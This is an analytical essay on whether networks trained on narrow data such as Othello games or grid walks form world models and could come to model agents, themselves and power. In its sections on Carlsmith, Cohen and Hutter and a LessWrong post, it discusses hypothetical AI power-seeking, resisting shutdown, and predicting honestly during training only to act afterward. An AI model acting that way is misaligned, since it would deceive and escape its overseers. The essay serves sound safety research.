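# Do world models learned in games and mazes imply broad modeling and strategic awareness?

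## The question and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, a world model is a trained system's internal representation of the situation its data come from. Engineers sometimes build one in deliberately, and sometimes one forms during training without being designed. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for these unplanned models in small neural networks trained on a single narrow task, such as continuing the record of a board game or finding a route through a maze. The findings matter to AI safety because some people generalize from them. They reason that if narrow training produces models of things not mentioned in the task, a system trained only for medical research, say, might also come to model the people around it, the ways of gaining power over them, and its own position as a machine that they can turn off.

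The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Yet they could read the contents of the squares from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

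People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In the comments under *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, one reader saw evidence that even such sparse data leads a network to form a model of the process that generated it. Another argued that an agent trained to win learns only as much of a model as it needs to win. If Othello had a button marked "win", the perfect agent would learn to press it on the first move and would learn nothing else about the game. The two readers were discussing slightly different kinds of system, since Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves and a predictor cannot skip the parts of the game that appear in its data.

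The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a moratorium on advanced AI development, warns about the safety of specialized systems in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025). The note describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that a system that keeps improving at medicine must at some point start to infer that world. MIRI grants that a system trained only on medical facts should get further before the first signs of danger than one that also learns psychology, programming and game theory. K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, was more hopeful about specialized systems. It offered language translation as an example of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe.

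### How researchers look inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. In next-token prediction, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and squares of the board in Othello-GPT. The output is a probability for every possible next token. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that followed, the loss on that step is −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The loss has no term for the board or the players. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center that hold discs from the start, and its designers did not build in the fact that B4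 and C4 are neighbors.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. The activations of a layer form a vector, or list of numbers, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training turns some directions in this space into features. In their example, how far the point lies along the direction for "furriness" reflects how strongly the input involves something furry.

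A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of an already trained network to predict some fact, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. If the probe predicts correctly on games outside its own training set, the activations carry that information. But a powerful enough probe could compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the network had worked out the board. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network with random weights and compared the error rates.

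Even if a probe reads a fact correctly, the network may not use it, since later layers may draw on other activations. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they change the activations while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. In the Othello experiments, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported one disc as black instead of white. This changes which moves are legal, so they could check whether the network's predictions matched the edited board or the real one. The method also works on large language models. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge and raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge.

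### What "world model" means

Some of the disagreement about games and mazes is about what "world model" means. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the term still has no universally accepted definition, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) treats the lack of a shared one as a fundamental obstacle to the field. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a world model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state. A system can use it to try out decisions before acting on them. Quanta Magazine used the image of a "computational snow globe" for this kind of model in 2025. But people also apply the label to video generators that produce convincing footage and don't model actions at all.

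Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions a user could answer with them. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorized answers. The next is a map, such as a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Answering that question requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Finding out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

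What researchers look for in a narrow-domain model, meaning a network trained from scratch on data from one bounded task, is usually a map. The sense of "world model" that fits is an internal representation from which one can read the hidden state of whatever produces the data, and which the network uses in its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a formal version. Call the world *W* (here, a game in progress) and let α be the process that turns it into data *X* (the list of moves). The network *f* maps *X* to an output *Y*. Cut it at some layer, so that *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁, and call the activations at the cut *Z*. Then *Z* contains a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, φ from *W* to *M* and *g* from *Z* to *M*, for which

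φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α.

Applying the probe *g* to the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently complex one could extract nearly anything.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute *M* directly from the input. It counts as emergent only if no such function can compute *M* from the output, because otherwise the task itself would require the model. It is causal if it also controls some aspect of the network's output. Good performance alone doesn't show that a system has a world model. A program could predict the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say the table contains a model of the game. The definition deliberately doesn't require the ability to simulate the results of actions,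 so a network can have a world model in this sense and still be unable to look even one move ahead.

### Planning and strategic awareness

The concern about AI seeking power depends on much more than a system having a world model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines two further properties. One is agentic planning, in which a system uses models of the world to plan how to reach its objectives and then acts on those plans. The models must represent how actions lead to outcomes, and the system must select actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion.

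This is a fairly low standard. A system meets it by coming close enough to planning that the description predicts its behavior, even if its objectives are short-term, change from one task to the next, and aren't represented in it by an explicit formula. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet it either, unless it produces the plan to bring about something it aims at.

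Carlsmith calls a planner strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real environment. As a test, he asks what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer both questions about as well as a person can, and would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo plans but fails this test, because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail it too.

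Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and an AI can have it without a motive to seek power. In the second essay of a later series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists what else an AI would need before it sought power in the dangerous way. It would have to care about outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful, and seeking power would have to look better to it than its best alternative, given the chance of failure and what it would have to do along the way. So a narrow-domain model with strategic awareness would meet one precondition for this behavior but might lack the others.

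### Why anyone expects it to arise

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planners with strategic awareness. First, they would be useful. People want AI to run companies and scientific projects, which seems to require planning in unfamiliar conditions and understanding what other agents are doing. Second, available techniques may favor such systems. The most efficient way to automate many tasks could be to train one general agent with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task, and training on huge collections of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation. Third, these properties could emerge as byproducts of sophistication, even in a system optimized for a task very different from acting as an agent, such as predicting text.

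The dispute over games and mazes is about what a network learns as a byproduct of its training. A network that starts from random weights and reads only Othello game records has no broad picture left over from earlier training, and its developers aren't trying to produce a strategist, so anything it models beyond the moves is an unintended result of the training process. Carlsmith makes the point abstractly, saying that a sophisticated system exposed to one kind of information might infer something else of strategic importance, even where humans could not have anticipated the inference. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the more specific claim that text is a projection of the world, from which a network trained to predict the next word learns about people and their hopes and motivations.

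Othello-GPT is a harmless instance of the pattern Carlsmith describes: trained on moves, it formed a representation of the board. How far the pattern extends is harder to say, and his own argument suggests a limit. He expects planning and broad world-modeling to arise without being intended because they are useful kinds of cognition, but for a narrow-domain model, cognition is useful only if it lowers the loss. Representing the board helps to predict the next legal move, while it is much less obvious how representing the researchers or the off switch would help. Carlsmith is also wary of arguments that a task must require some ability because humans use that ability to do it, and he calls the track record of such arguments "quite poor".

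But he puts most weight on usefulness, and that reason does not depend on what happens inside an Othello network. Evidence that narrow training does not produce strategic awareness would weaken the case that it will arise by accident, but would do little to stop a company from building a strategically aware system on purpose.

### The steps between a board and strategic awareness

Getting from "this network models its board" to "narrow training may produce strategic awareness" requires establishing five things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

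1. The network has a model of the task state: the board, the maze, the street plan. This is the world model in the sense above, and it takes a probe and an intervention to show it.

2. It has a model of the agents behind the data, that is, of someone's skill, beliefs, goals or intentions. Prediction can produce at least a crude one. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favorable. Fixing the neuron at one made the network write positive continuations, and fixing it at zero made it write negative ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, although a record of the tone of the text so far would fit the same evidence.

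3. It plans, choosing its outputs by representing and evaluating their future consequences. A network that has merely absorbed which moves good players make in which positions can play well without doing this.

4. It has a self-model, a representation of itself as a thing in the world that people can train, copy, change or switch off. Keeping track of which discs are its own is not enough. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a closely related property, situational awareness, as a model's understanding that it is a model in a training process, along with what that process will reward.

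5. It has strategic awareness, so that what it plans with includes the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real environment.

The five steps do not have to appear in this order. AlphaGo plans without a self-model. A language model might accurately describe what happens when engineers shut down a server without that description affecting how it chooses its words. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and the same questions apply to every case, from Othello and mazes through chess, poker and Diplomacy to language models. The first question is what produced the data, because a list of random legal moves and a list of human champions' moves look alike, but a model can learn very different things from them.

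## Why prediction can reward modeling whatever produced the data

Training rewards Othello-GPT for representing the board only because this helps it predict legal moves, and the same reasoning applies to anything else that affects the data. When the moves come from human players, their skill and habits affect what they play next, so a network that picked up on these would predict better. We can call training's tendency to reward any internal model that lowers prediction error *prediction pressure*. People who expect narrow training to produce broad models usually rely on this tendency, and a little information theory shows how widely it applies.

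### The case for expecting a lot from prediction

The short story *That Alien Message* (2008), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how much a strong enough reasoner could infer from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, distant stars begin to flicker, sending about four million bits over a month and a half. Scientists come to suspect that the bits depict objects in a five-dimensional space. As more pictures arrive over the following decades, they derive much of the physics of that space, and eventually they understand the senders' thinking well enough to manipulate them. Yudkowsky argues that even these people use their data inefficiently, and that an ideal reasoner watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

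Yudkowsky later applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT language models, which learn to predict text from the internet. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so contrary to a common assumption, such a model is not necessarily limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text. For example, a hash function turns any text into a short code that nobody knows how to reverse. Anyone can compute a text's code and write it down, followed by the text. To predict the text from the code, a model would need to reverse the function. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting someone's next mistake takes detailed knowledge of that person.

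Inferring what a document's author believes and wants can help a model continue the document as that author would. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes do this, partially and approximately. Andreas's toy demonstration uses an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by a single author, whose type is not labeled. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, on 10,000 of these articles. By the fifth token of a new article, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it generated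 type A statements 89% of the time.

The network represented the articles' authors, and this representation affected its output. But an author's "belief" here is only which of three lists the author draws from, and the author's type affects every statement in the article. The experiment shows that a crude model of an agent can form when it greatly improves prediction.

A network could model agents much better than this without having goals of its own. The pseudonymous writer Janus compares a trained predictor to the laws of physics, which apply to people and rocks alike. On this view, the network is a simulator, and the characters in its text are things it simulates. It can continue a ruthless schemer's speech and then, given a different opening, the speech of the schemer's victim.

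Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a perfect predictor of internet text would far exceed human intelligence, but replied that the loss function alone does not determine how a real network makes its predictions. The network might reason about the world in its own way to work out what a person will write, or it might reach its conclusions by repeating reasoning steps it copied from people. Christiano suggested comparing a model's answers when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly with its answers when it predicts what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second set of answers is better, a good part of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning.

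He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about models that are far from perfect. If you could see your opponent's move in advance in rock-paper-scissors, but only in encrypted form, playing perfectly would mean breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A program that wins a third of its games does no better than guessing and has made no progress on breaking the encryption.

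### The entropy floor

To calculate what an internal model is worth, split the loss into two parts. Let *p* be the true probability of the next token given everything so far, and let *q* be the probability that the network gives it. Measured in bits, the loss on that token is −log₂ *q*, which equals −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p*/*q*). Averaging over the data gives

expected loss = H(next token | past) + D(*p* ‖ *q*).

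The first term, the entropy floor, is a conditional entropy. It measures the uncertainty about the next token that remains after the best possible use of the past. The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce the divergence but not the floor, which is a property of the data source. For a fair coin, the floor is one bit per toss, and knowing more about the person tossing the coin does not lower it.

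The floor does not depend on how much computation a prediction takes. A hash code may have only one plausible source text, so the floor for predicting that text is close to zero, but a model that cannot break the hash function will stay far above it. Similarly, computers usually generate "random" game moves with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could infer the formula and the seed, and then predict every move exactly. Training is very unlikely to find this solution, because it improves a network in small steps, and a half-correct guess about the generator barely improves the predictions. Yudkowsky's argument holds for the ideal reasoner, but for a trained network one can treat the moves as truly random.

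### What a predictor has to keep from the past

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out what the best possible predictor needs to remember. They group histories into causal states, where two histories share a state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. If a program plays Othello by picking uniformly among the legal moves, two openings that lead to the same position, with the same player to move, belong to the same causal state because each possible continuation has the same probability after either opening.

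The causal state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that any other summary that predicts equally well at every distance into the future must distinguish between different causal states, except in cases of probability zero. It may make further distinctions, but they don't improve its predictions. The predictor built on causal states therefore stores the least information of all the optimal predictors, a result that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) restates.

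An ideal predictor must distinguish two histories if they lead to different futures, but not otherwise. If the moves in an Othello game are chosen at random from the legal ones, the predictor needs to know at most the position and whose turn it is. It may need even less, because near the end of a game the color of some discs can no longer affect which moves are legal. If the players are human, the predictor also has to track their skill. Two games might reach the same position, one through a series of blunders and the other through sound play, and the player who has blundered will probably blunder again.

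The same reasoning gives a limit. Let *B* be what the network already represents, such as the board, and let *Z* be a hidden variable, meaning a fact about the data source that affects the data but isn't written in it. The most that modeling *Z* can save on the next move is

H(next move | *B*) − H(next move | *B*, *Z*).

This is zero if the next move has the same distribution whatever *Z* is. If that holds at every later move, *Z* is not worth modeling. The past must also contain some evidence about *Z*. If a player secretly decides before the game to resign on move 30, the decision affects the record but leaves no trace in the first 29 moves, so a predictor can't anticipate the resignation. Yudkowsky accepts this limit in *That Alien Message*, which notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation.

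Facts about a network's developers or its off switch normally have no effect on the moves in game records, so training on those records doesn't reward the network for representing them. That conclusion is harder to draw for medical research, MIRI's example, because the decisions of doctors, patients and trial funders all affect which results end up in the data.

### What knowing the player is worth

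Suppose that half the players in a collection of games are strong and find the best move 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and find it 40% of the time. The network only has to predict whether the next move will be the best one. If it ignores the differences between players, it should always assign this a probability of 60%. The table gives the average loss in bits per move.

| Player | Loss when predicting 60% | Loss when predicting the player's own rate |
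|---|---:|---:|
| Strong (80%) | 0.854 | 0.722 |
| Weak (40%) | 1.088 | 0.971 |
| Average | 0.971 | 0.846 |

Modeling the player therefore saves at most 0.125 bits a move. This is an instance of an inequality that Shalizi and Crutchfield use in their proofs: the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts.

The network can't save the full amount at once because it has to infer the player's type from the moves. Every best move doubles the odds that the player is strong (0.8 against 0.4), and every other move cuts them to a third (0.2 against 0.6). After one move, this inference saves only 0.02 bits on the next. But because there are only two types, equally common, having to infer the type reduces the total saving over the whole game by at most one bit. Over 40 moves by the same player, the network still saves about four bits.

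Representing the board can reduce prediction loss much more than knowing the player's type. If a position has ten legal moves and a program picks one at random, the lowest possible average loss is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A network that gave equal probability to all 60 of Othello-GPT's squares would have a loss of 5.91 bits. Knowing which moves are legal therefore reduces the loss by 2.59 bits, about twenty times the maximum reduction from knowing the player's type in the other example. When moves are random, modeling the player can't reduce the loss, because no move depends on skill.

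A network can't use a player's skill to predict moves until it can tell good moves from bad ones, so a model of the player should form after the network has learned a good deal about the game. Researchers have found representations of player skill in networks trained on chess transcripts. In the example, though, a single number for skill is enough to get the full improvement in prediction. Representing the player as a person with beliefs, or as someone the network could influence, would not improve its predictions further.

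### Tests on sources with known answers

The theory describes the best possible predictor, and a trained network may not resemble it. To test whether it does, researchers have designed data sources for which they can calculate the best predictor's internal states and compare them with the network's.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict tokens from a source called Mess3. Mess3 moves at random among three hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure which state the source is in, but can keep a probability for each state and update all three with every new token. Each set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer reaches form a fractal.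 The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and found that a linear map from these activations to the triangle closely reproduced the fractal. The match became closer as the transformer's prediction loss fell.

They also tested a source in which different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The network's activations still distinguished between these beliefs, as the theory of causal states would suggest, even though the training loss scores only one token at a time.

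An ideal observer updates its beliefs after each token in turn, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, found that attention in the Mess3 networks adds up a contribution from each earlier token, with weights that fall with distance and hardly depend on which tokens they apply to. This produces a fractal with a markedly different structure from the ideal one, which appears only in the final layer.

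*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses data from a random walk on a grid. Each step goes left, right, up or down, and the walker has to reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Given the current position and the number of steps taken, the earlier steps add nothing to a prediction of the rest of the walk. Predicting only the next step can require less information. In one version, the researchers placed obstacles so that the walker can only go up or down at three positions, with the same probabilities at all three, even though the walks tend to continue differently afterward.

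Small transformers reached the entropy floor on these walks. Right after the first attention step, three numbers explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in their activations: the two coordinates of the position, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. Attention averages over all the earlier moves about equally, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors, so a step left cancels a step right and the average gives the walker's net displacement. The average discards the order of the steps, which is irrelevant to the future. The later layers turn the position into probabilities for the next step, differently for each version of the walk.

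But the activations also kept the three obstacle positions apart, although the next step is the same for all of them, so a network can represent something even when that doesn't improve its next prediction. The researchers explain that computing the position takes little computation with attention, so the network keeps it whether or not the next prediction depends on it. This is a reason for caution about the limit derived above, which describes what training rewards and isn't a complete list of what a network may contain. Still, the network could calculate the position from the moves it had seen, and the position matters to later steps. Such a by-product can't contain facts that left no trace in the data.

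The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the walks. These reached the same loss, and probes could recover the position from them too, but the position was mixed in with other information instead of forming a separate stage. Even in this tiny world, the loss doesn't determine which method a network learns, as Christiano pointed out.

In another version of the walk, the program randomly picks one of two possible endpoints before each walk and doesn't reveal it, so the predictor has to estimate where the walker is heading. The walker's position and the time left capture everything the past reveals about the endpoint, so a network doesn't need to remember earlier clues separately. Guessing well where something is going can therefore look like inferring a goal without requiring a model of an agent.

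These are tiny worlds with exact solutions. The grid-walker study also did not test its networks on walks unlike those in training. Other networks, trained on routes and orbits, have predicted well without learning the law that governs their data.

### What scale changes

A larger network can bring the loss closer to the floor, but not below it. On the grid walks, even networks with one layer reached the floor, so a larger network couldn't reduce the loss any further on the same data. The same would apply to random Othello games once a network gives every legal move its correct probability.

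Other changes can lower the floor on prediction error. A longer context can reduce the average uncertainty about the next token and can never increase it. Richer records, such as chess games that include the time each player spent on each move, can also reduce it. Both changes give the network more information to infer from, unlike enlarging the network, which helps it use the information it already has.

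Data from people leave far more room for improvement, because what someone plays or writes depends on many weak causes, such as tiredness, a book they read last year or a dislike of their opponent. If modeling one such cause saves 0.1 bits on one token in 10,000, it saves an average of 0.00001 bits per token. A small network that still makes mistakes about the rules of the game can save more by using its capacity to fix those. But a large network may already have made all the bigger savings, and over a trillion tokens this small one adds up to ten million bits.

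Scale therefore matters most when humans produced the data. Even if researchers find no agent model in a small network trained on human games, a much larger network trained on the same games might contain one. The larger network won't necessarily model every weak cause, since some are too rare to distinguish from noise and others take too much computation to be useful. But more things become worth modeling as the network grows, and this part of the argument for concern is consistent with the mathematics.

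### Does good prediction require choosing what to think about?

A different argument is that a very good predictor would need goals as well as models. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. He argues that, contrary to a common assumption, it would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to acquire and how to search an enormous number of possibilities for an answer.

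Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct this as the "attention director argument". A system that imitates people has to predict what they would do. Predicting this very accurately sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention and what to think about, and those decisions must serve accurate prediction. According to the argument, complete control over humanity would help with most goals, so the part of the system that directs its thinking will recognize this and try to take control.

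Cohen and Hutter answer that accuracy on the current prediction is a very short-term goal, so seizing power would be a strange way to reach it. Their main objection concerns how the part of the system that directs attention would model the effects of its choices. In the simpler of two possible models, a choice affects only the computation under way. In the other, it also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Both models fit everything the system has experienced, since its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before that computation finished. Cohen and Hutter expect the system to learn the simpler model.

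One could object that a system able to predict people already needs a detailed model of Earth, and Earth includes the computer, so the more complicated model requires nothing extra. The reply is that choosing between actions requires knowing what would happen under each, including those the system won't take. A description of Earth contains only what the computer actually does. To plan with it, the system would need an additional rule for inserting its possible choices at the right place in the description, and nothing in its experience has required one.

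This seems to me the weakest step if the predictor has read a lot about computers and how engineers train AI. Such a system might make the connection easily, and how simple a model looks on paper is an uncertain guide to what a neural network will learn. The reply is much stronger for a narrow-domain model, because a network trained on chess records has no detailed model of Earth in which to locate itself.

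A 2022 LessWrong post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues from the decisions a predictor makes inside its own network. Long before it could break out of its computer, a predictor would be making thousands of small decisions per second about which inputs to weigh and which computations to continue. Training shapes these decisions to serve accurate prediction. If the system later became able to hack its own hardware for more computing power, the natural extension would be to use that ability to predict accurately too. The post presents this as a default assumption, without expressing confidence in it.

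A commenter objected that ordinary training on a fixed set of data works against such plans. If part of a network gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier, its loss rises immediately, and the later benefit never feeds back into training, so gradual adjustment will weaken that part. The post's author answered that a capable enough planner would predict honestly during training and act only afterward, so training would not remove it. The commenter replied that the same is true of a network that predicts well in training and then crashes when people start to use it. Both fit the training data, but that is no reason to expect either one. The post's author would still have to explain how small improvements in prediction would lead to the planner in particular.

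The toy transformers offer a little evidence about the starting point. On the grid walks, attention averaged over all earlier moves, and on Mess3 it followed a nearly fixed pattern of weights. Neither attention pattern requires a goal. Harder problems may well require a more selective search, and Cohen and Hutter don't deny that a predictor could contain goal-directed parts. They also restrict their conclusion to systems that learn by imitation. They consider advanced long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning a serious danger, because that training rewards competence at reaching a goal, whether or not the resulting behavior resembles a human's.

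## Othello-GPT: learning a board from random games

Othello has far more possible states than a short grid walk, but its rules are just as exact, so researchers can still compare a network's representation of the board with the actual board. Play starts with two black and two white discs on the four center squares, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change color. A player who can't trap any discs misses a turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

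Discs never move or leave the board, so a list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but not which player owns each disc. A single move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may change color many times in a game. Someone with only the list has to work through these changes to tell which moves are legal.

### The 2022 experiment

Li and colleagues used a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per move in each layer. They trained one network on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships.

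Li and colleagues write that they made the synthetic games by "uniformly sampling leaves" of the game tree, where each leaf is a finished game. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which studies the same network, describes a program that chooses uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. These procedures can select the same move with different probabilities. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and only one game can follow the first while three can follow the second. Sampling leaves would select the second move 75% of the time, and choosing uniformly among legal moves would select it 50% of the time.

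The sampling method affects what a network could gain by learning. If the program sampled leaves of the game tree, the best predictor would have to estimate how many games could follow each move, which takes some form of looking ahead. If it chose uniformly among legal moves, the predictor would only need to know which moves are legal. The trained network's output fits uniform choice. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network gives each of *K* legal moves a probability of about 1/*K*. Sampling leaves exactly would also require counting the finished games that can follow each move, which is impractical for a tree as large as Othello's.

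Li and colleagues first measured how often each network's top prediction was an illegal move. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probe took only weighted sums of the activations, while the nonlinear probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error each type of probe reached in any layer.

| Network | Top prediction illegal | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
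|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on an untrained network do better than that because its activations depend on the moves and so carry some information about the board. The evidence that the network learned to compute the board is the large drop in the nonlinear probe's error after the network was trained.

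The network might instead have memorized games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million synthetic games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of the game tree. On sequences that were not in its training data, the new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. It could not have relied on memorized games for these predictions, though its training data probably included some of the same positions, since different sequences can lead to the same position.

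The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes. In 1,000 positions, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different state for one square. They then took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Scored against the edited board, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

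The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had not been trained on any game that led to these boards, yet its predictions followed the rules on them. This is hard to explain unless the later layers compute legal moves from the represented board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

A linear probe should have been able to read the board if the network represented it as directions in activation space, but only the nonlinear probe worked well. Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for those trained with color labels.

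A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *s* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

*r* = *c* × *s*

is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe can read *r* if the network represents it as a direction. To recover the color, a probe has to compute *c* = *r* × *s*, and a weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs together. A small nonlinear network can, which would explain the earlier result.

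This discovery made interventions much simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, guided by the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues just added a vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

If every disc on an Othello board changed color, Black's legal moves would become White's. A network that represents each disc relative to the player about to move therefore needs only one set of rules for both players.

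Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so the direction that researchers named "mine" refers to black on one turn and white on the next. To keep track of this, the model needs little more than whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, that attend only to every other move. Tracking whose turn it is doesn't require a self-model, which would have to represent the system that makes the predictions. That system isn't one of the two players and never appears in the games.

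### A board made of many small rules

Othello-GPT has to compute the whole board largely in parallel. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following a list of moves would, because each update would need the finished board from the move before, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Othello-GPT easily identifies empty squares. Attention in the first layer gathers which squares the players have already used, and Nanda and colleagues could then separate empty squares from the rest with 98.9% accuracy. Working out which player owns each disc takes longer. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found by earlier researchers in one of the first layers, that makes a rough guess. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 have discs on them, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is often right, because a move to A4 may well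 have captured that row, but it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

To find out how much of the network works this way, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, such as whether D1 holds an opposing disc. In one of the later layers, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

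The researchers then switched off the neurons that their trees had matched to one such line. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but in most cases the rest of the network kept the move's probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't follow such local rules.

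Othello-GPT meets the definition of having a world model, even though it relies on many local rules, because one can read the board from its activations and the network uses that information. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and it still keeps track of the board. The local rules do matter for reliability, since a collection of good guesses can fail in unusual positions where an exact procedure would not.

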